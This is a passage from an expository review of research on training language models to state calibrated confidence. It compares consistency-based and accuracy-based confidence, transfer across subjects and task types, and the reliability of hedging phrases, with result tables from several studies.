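On every dataset, trained confidence came to track consistency before accuracy. Its correlation with consistency peaked early and then stayed level. On arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency almost at once, even on held-out questions. On the academic and medical questions, the models eventually learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but their confidence on held-out subjects still followed consistency more closely. A developer who checked only the training questions would therefore see confidence keep improving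 long after the improvement had stopped carrying over to other subjects.

A probe at the end of the network might pick up consistency only because the model is about to turn the same activity into option probabilities. Yax and colleagues ruled this out by retraining everything with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to .55, but confidence on academic and medical questions still followed consistency. The advantage of accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared, falling from .27 to .02, and the link with distance fell from .49 to .07. So a model has some estimate of its own consistency well before it produces an answer, while information about its record on particular kinds of questions seems to become available only later in the network.

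Yax and colleagues compare consistency to self-observation, and knowledge of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn from the model's past results. Moon found that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are difficult in general, an example of the second kind of knowledge.

### The mistakes that consistency cannot reveal

Consistency is a useful cue because competent models tend to be right when they strongly favor one option. But a model that has absorbed a false belief may favor it just as strongly. Suppose a model gives its favorite option 91% and the other three 3% each on a large group of questions, and the favorite is right on 70% of them. If consistency is the model's only cue, all these questions look alike. The squared error is then lowest when it predicts its average accuracy on every one:

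0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.03 ≈ 65%

This prediction is right on average, but it is 26 points too low where the favorite is right and 62 points too high where the favorite is wrong. Qwen3.5-9B made the second kind of error on many of the medical questions, where its predictions were far too high and its accuracy was close to zero. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. To go lower, it would have needed some sign that its favorite option was less likely to be right than a random one.

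Training can't easily remove such errors, because the model has no access to the truth apart from what it has learned. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect errors they make confidently. They cite Caziot and Mamassian (2021), who found that people's confidence in what they see also reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

A model can rely on a cue that works on every subject and still be miscalibrated on some of them. In the example, a model that learned to predict 65% for this level of consistency might face a new subject where its favorite answer is right only 40% of the time. Its average accuracy there would be about 38%, so it would be overconfident by 26 points. It could still rank questions well, as long as more consistent answers were more often right. So we should expect discrimination to transfer to new subjects better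 than calibration does. Yax and colleagues mainly measured correlations, which don't change if every prediction is 20 points too high, so we can't tell from their results how well calibrated the models were on new datasets.

The experiments covered only small, compressed models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Working through a problem may expose a mistake that a model would have made confidently in an immediate answer. The experiments also used only one measure of similarity to determine distance from the training data.

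### Whether log-score training gives general awareness

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained models with the log score and found that the improvement in calibration carried over to tasks outside the training data. They take this as a sign of "general confidence awareness".

Their method separates the answer from the confidence. The model first answers a question, and the answer then stays fixed while the model states a confidence from 0 to 10. If c is this confidence divided by 10, the reward before rescaling is

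ln c for a right answer, and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one

The researchers keep c slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. Because the reward changes only the confidence, the model can't gain by failing on purpose.

They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on CommonsenseQA and on medical exam questions from MedQA. For comparison, they trained a probe to predict correctness from the unchanged model's internal activity.

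| Test | ECE: untrained | ECE: probe | ECE: trained | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: probe | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | .35 | .02 | .02 | .59 | .82 | .86 |
| CommonsenseQA | .28 | .48 | .29 | .54 | .54 | .64 |
| MedQA | .45 | .21 | .11 | .51 | .55 | .66 |

On trivia, training nearly eliminated the calibration error without changing accuracy. Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved, though expected calibration error stayed between .09 and .15 in three of them. On the unfamiliar tests, the trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the probe or the untrained model did, so the model learned something not specific to trivia.

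On CommonsenseQA, however, the trained model's ECE was about the same as before training. It got 72% of the questions right, so if its calibration error were all overconfidence, its average confidence would exceed 100%. It must therefore have been underconfident on some answers. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, which had also trained on harder questions, was underconfident on the same test.

Consistency could explain much of this. On trivia, Bani-Harouni and colleagues also measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, which had an AUROC of .82. The trained model reached .86, so its confidence may have reflected more than consistency. That would fit with Yax and colleagues' finding that confidence follows accuracy near the training questions. But the trained model's confidence may also simply have been a better estimate of its consistency, since agreement among a limited number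 of samples is a noisy measure.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for CommonsenseQA or MedQA. The untrained model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more whatever the question, so its AUROC would have improved if its confidence had even roughly tracked its consistency. A better test of general awareness would compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers that have the same consistency, on an unfamiliar subject. If the model stated higher confidence for the right ones, it would be using a cue other than consistency.

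The drop in AUROC from .86 on trivia to about .65 elsewhere is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem. Both unfamiliar tests are multiple choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses that no measure of confidence could identify. The model also stated its confidence after answering, and seeing the answer may provide cues that Yax and colleagues' models lacked, since they had to predict their accuracy beforehand.

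In a further test, Bani-Harouni and colleagues used questions with several right answers and asked for a confidence in each answer. The model trained on single-answer questions had an ECE of .18 and an AUROC of .66, compared with .53 and .60 for the untrained model and .11 and .73 for a model trained on this task. Training on single-answer questions thus gave part of the benefit of training on questions with several answers.

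### Judging one question and comparing two

If training improves a model's underlying sense of what it knows, the model should also do better on other tasks that use this sense. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this with two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it saw two questions and, before answering both, said which one it was more likely to answer correctly.

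They built the training targets from the model's own consistency:

1. Sample several answers to each question and find the share that match the most common one.
2. Check how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement.
3. Use that accuracy, with a little random noise, as the target confidence for a single question.
4. For a pair of questions, use the one with the higher agreement as the right choice.

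If answers with 80% agreement are right 60% of the time, for example, the target for such a question is about 60%, even if the model got that question wrong. The answer key affects the target only through this average, so anything these models learned about individual questions came from the consistency of their answers.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on a mix of MMLU-Pro, grade-school math and trivia questions, then tested it on three unfamiliar sets: TruthfulQA, the medical questions of MetaMedQA, and the legal questions of LegalBench. In the table, the comparison score is the chance that the model picks the question on which its sampled answers agree more.

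| Training | Single: TruthfulQA AUROC | Single: MetaMedQA AUROC | Single: LegalBench AUROC | Pairs: TruthfulQA | Pairs: MetaMedQA | Pairs: LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .67 | .71 | .58 | .59 | .67 | .55 |
| Single questions | .73 | .75 | .63 | .57 | .67 | .50 |
| Comparisons | .63 | .69 | .58 | .68 | .75 | .58 |
| Both | .76 | .79 | .66 | .71 | .78 | .71 |

Training the model to state its confidence on single questions or to compare questions carried over to new subjects, but mostly not to the other task. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of improving one shared sense of uncertainty. In the one exception, single-question training raised the comparison result on MetaMedQA from .66 to .74 when they scored comparisons by which question the model got right. Timing could account for some of the failure to transfer, since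 the model compared questions before answering but stated its confidence alongside its answer.

Training on both tasks gave better results on all three unfamiliar sets than training on either alone. The joint model may also have seen more examples, so variety might not be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B benefited less. Joint training raised its average AUROC on single questions from .70 to .74, but its score on comparisons was .66, below the .69 from training on comparisons alone.

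The level of confidence carried over less reliably than the ranking did. For GPT-4.1-mini, single-question training reduced ECE from .23 to .18 on MetaMedQA and from .33 to .20 on LegalBench, and joint training reduced both to .15. On TruthfulQA, ECE rose from .10 to .18 after single-question training, although the change wasn't statistically significant. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat very consistently, so we would expect a target based on consistency to do badly there.

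The results on familiar subjects also show that consistency and correctness are different. After training on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini got better at picking the math problem with more consistent answers, and its score rose from .61 to .75. It didn't get better at picking the problem it would get right, scoring .75 before training and .74 after.

### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

Calibration depends on the kind of task for commercial models as well as for small models with special training. *BAS* (2026), which scores confidence by the decisions it supports, found that leading models had an ECE close to zero on MedQA but were severely overconfident in harder settings. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models on tasks of gradually increasing difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, as people usually are.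 This pattern occurs whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does.

Confidence training can transfer quite well from one reasoning task to another. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small chat models on grade-school math problems. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and used the share of correct ones as the target confidence. They trained only the confidence, not the reasoning or the answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

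| Test | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (familiar) | 69% | 71% | .21 | .06 | .51 | .81 |
| MATH-500 | 41% | 57% | .47 | .18 | .50 | .63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65% | 69% | .23 | .06 | .54 | .73 |

The model also began to write longer solutions and check its work when its confidence was low, although no training example demonstrated this. On grade-school math, about 20% of its solutions included such checks, up from under 1.5% before training. The extra checking may explain the higher accuracy.

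A lower ECE after training doesn't always mean that a model has learned to recognize its mistakes. When Jang and colleagues assigned the target confidences at random, ECE on grade-school math was only about .05 higher than with the correct targets, still well below the original .21. So much of the improvement can come simply from changing the numbers the model states. On MATH-500, ECE fell from .38 to .26 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smaller of the two models, while its AUROC stayed at .60.

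*Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, divides tasks into two families, one that depends mainly on reasoning and one that depends mainly on finding or copying information. Training on one task improved calibration on others in the same family, but training across the two families worsened both calibration and accuracy.

According to the paper, this is because confidence means something different in each family. For example, a model answering a question about a company's annual report might be 90% sure that it has found the right table and 60% sure of its calculation. Training on questions that only require finding a figure would teach it to report its confidence in the table, which is a poor guide to whether the arithmetic is right. The proposed solution is to separate uncertainty about reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence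 is. With this separation, the effects of ordinary training on examples carried across the two families.

The boundary between the families can't be absolute. RLCR training on HotpotQA, where the model has to find facts in supplied paragraphs, had a benefit that carried over to MATH-500. But HotpotQA also involves some reasoning, because the model has to combine the facts it finds. Steyvers and colleagues trained on a mixture of academic questions, math and trivia without interference, but none of these tasks required the model to find an answer in a supplied text.

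Given these results, developers can train a model on a wide mixture of tasks and ways of reporting confidence. If they know which distinctions between kinds of uncertainty matter, they can instead specify in advance which kinds the model should report separately.

### Confidence learned from wording

In *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, Xia (2026) concludes that models may learn to state confidence from linguistic patterns rather than from evidence about the content. Xia also finds that confidence estimates often change with the wording of the prompt but respond too little to changes in the answer's meaning, whereas a good measure of correctness should depend on the meaning and not the wording.

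The conclusion about training rests on work by Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They studied open models from the OLMo and Llama families, whose developers have published some or all of the training data. For each of about 4,800 questions, they took these steps:

1. Have the model answer the question and state the probability that the answer is right.
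2. Find ten training documents that share words with the question and answer.
3. Find ten more that share words with the request for confidence and the stated number.
4. Estimate each document's influence by comparing two gradients, which are the directions in which training on a text would change the model's weights. One gradient comes from the document and the other from the whole exchange with the model.
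5. Compare every document in the first group with every document in the second, and count how often each group has the greater influence.

If documents about the subject win more often, the ratio of their wins to their losses is above 1.

| Model | Ratio | Share of comparisons won by documents about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% |

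In the largest of the three models, documents that merely resembled the confidence request usually had more influence than documents about the question's subject. Some of the resembling documents were unrelated to the question and shared little with the exchange except a word such as "confidence". Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to such superficial patterns. But three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and the newer of the two 7-billion-parameter models relied more on subject matter than the older one.

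The measure has a more serious problem. When the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed. OLMo 2 13B went from 0.78 to 0.75, and OLMo 2 7B from 1.42 to 1.41. They interpret this as a sign that the method is robust. But it probably means that the method measures influence on the exchange as a whole and provides little evidence about where the confidence figure came from.

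The search for documents also relied on shared words, so it could miss a relevant passage with different wording. A model can learn about a subject and about expressing confidence from the same document. The study makes it plausible that models learn partly how to sound confident, but it doesn't establish how much of their stated confidence comes from imitation.

Experiments on the prompt give broadly similar results. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that confidence reflects an answer's plausibility and origin as well as its correctness. As an example of the effect of origin, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. *Asking Is Not Enough* recommends that researchers report exactly which answer they scored and in what context.

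### Hedging words in different subjects

Most people who use a model read phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely", not percentages. These phrases could be useful even if a model uses them differently from people, as long as it uses them consistently. A reader could learn, for example, that one model's "perhaps" means an 80% chance.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often answers containing a particular phrase were right. The figure varied considerably between datasets and followed the model's overall accuracy. If a model's "I think" answers are right 80% of the time on trivia but only 50% on law, a reader who learned what the phrase means from trivia would trust the legal answers far too much.

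In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether the phrases at least match a model's own uncertainty. For each sentence in a response, they sampled further responses to the same question and used another model to check how many contradicted the sentence. If 3 of 10 did, the model's internal confidence in the sentence was 70%. A phrase's internal confidence is the average over all sentences that contain it. This measures consistency, so it doesn't depend on whether the model is right.

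They calculated these averages for 13 models on 11 datasets and used them to predict the internal confidence of new sentences. The table gives the average error of these predictions and the correlation between the phrases' order on one dataset and their order on another.

| Model | Error: same dataset | Error: different dataset | Order: all answers | Order: hedged answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
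| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .11 | .22 | .86 | .39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .16 | .29 | .46 | .18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | .12 | .21 | .77 | .78 |
| Qwen3 4B | .10 | .20 | .79 | .47 |
| Qwen3 32B | .11 | .13 | .88 | .27 |

For all 13 models, the error was larger on a different dataset. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the phrases comes from treating the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Across subjects, a model is usually more consistent when it doesn't hedge. Among the hedging phrases, the order was much less stable in four of these five models. A reader can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from how it hedges.

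Larger models had smaller errors across datasets, partly because their phrases differed less in internal confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error on a different dataset, .12, but within a typical dataset the standard deviation of its phrases' internal confidence was 8% of their average. If that average were 90%, most phrases would fall within about 7 points of it. Phrases this close together are stable across datasets because they all mean nearly the same thing.

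Liu and Cohan used a prompt to tell four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brings models' use of hedging phrases closer to how people understand them. But here the prompt reduced the differences in internal confidence between phrases, and it didn't make the phrases' meanings more stable across subjects.

Developers could instead have the model state a number, then convert that number into words using a fixed rule, as RLMF does. "Probably" can then stand for the same range of numbers in medicine as in trivia, but it will still mislead readers on any subject where the model's number is wrong.
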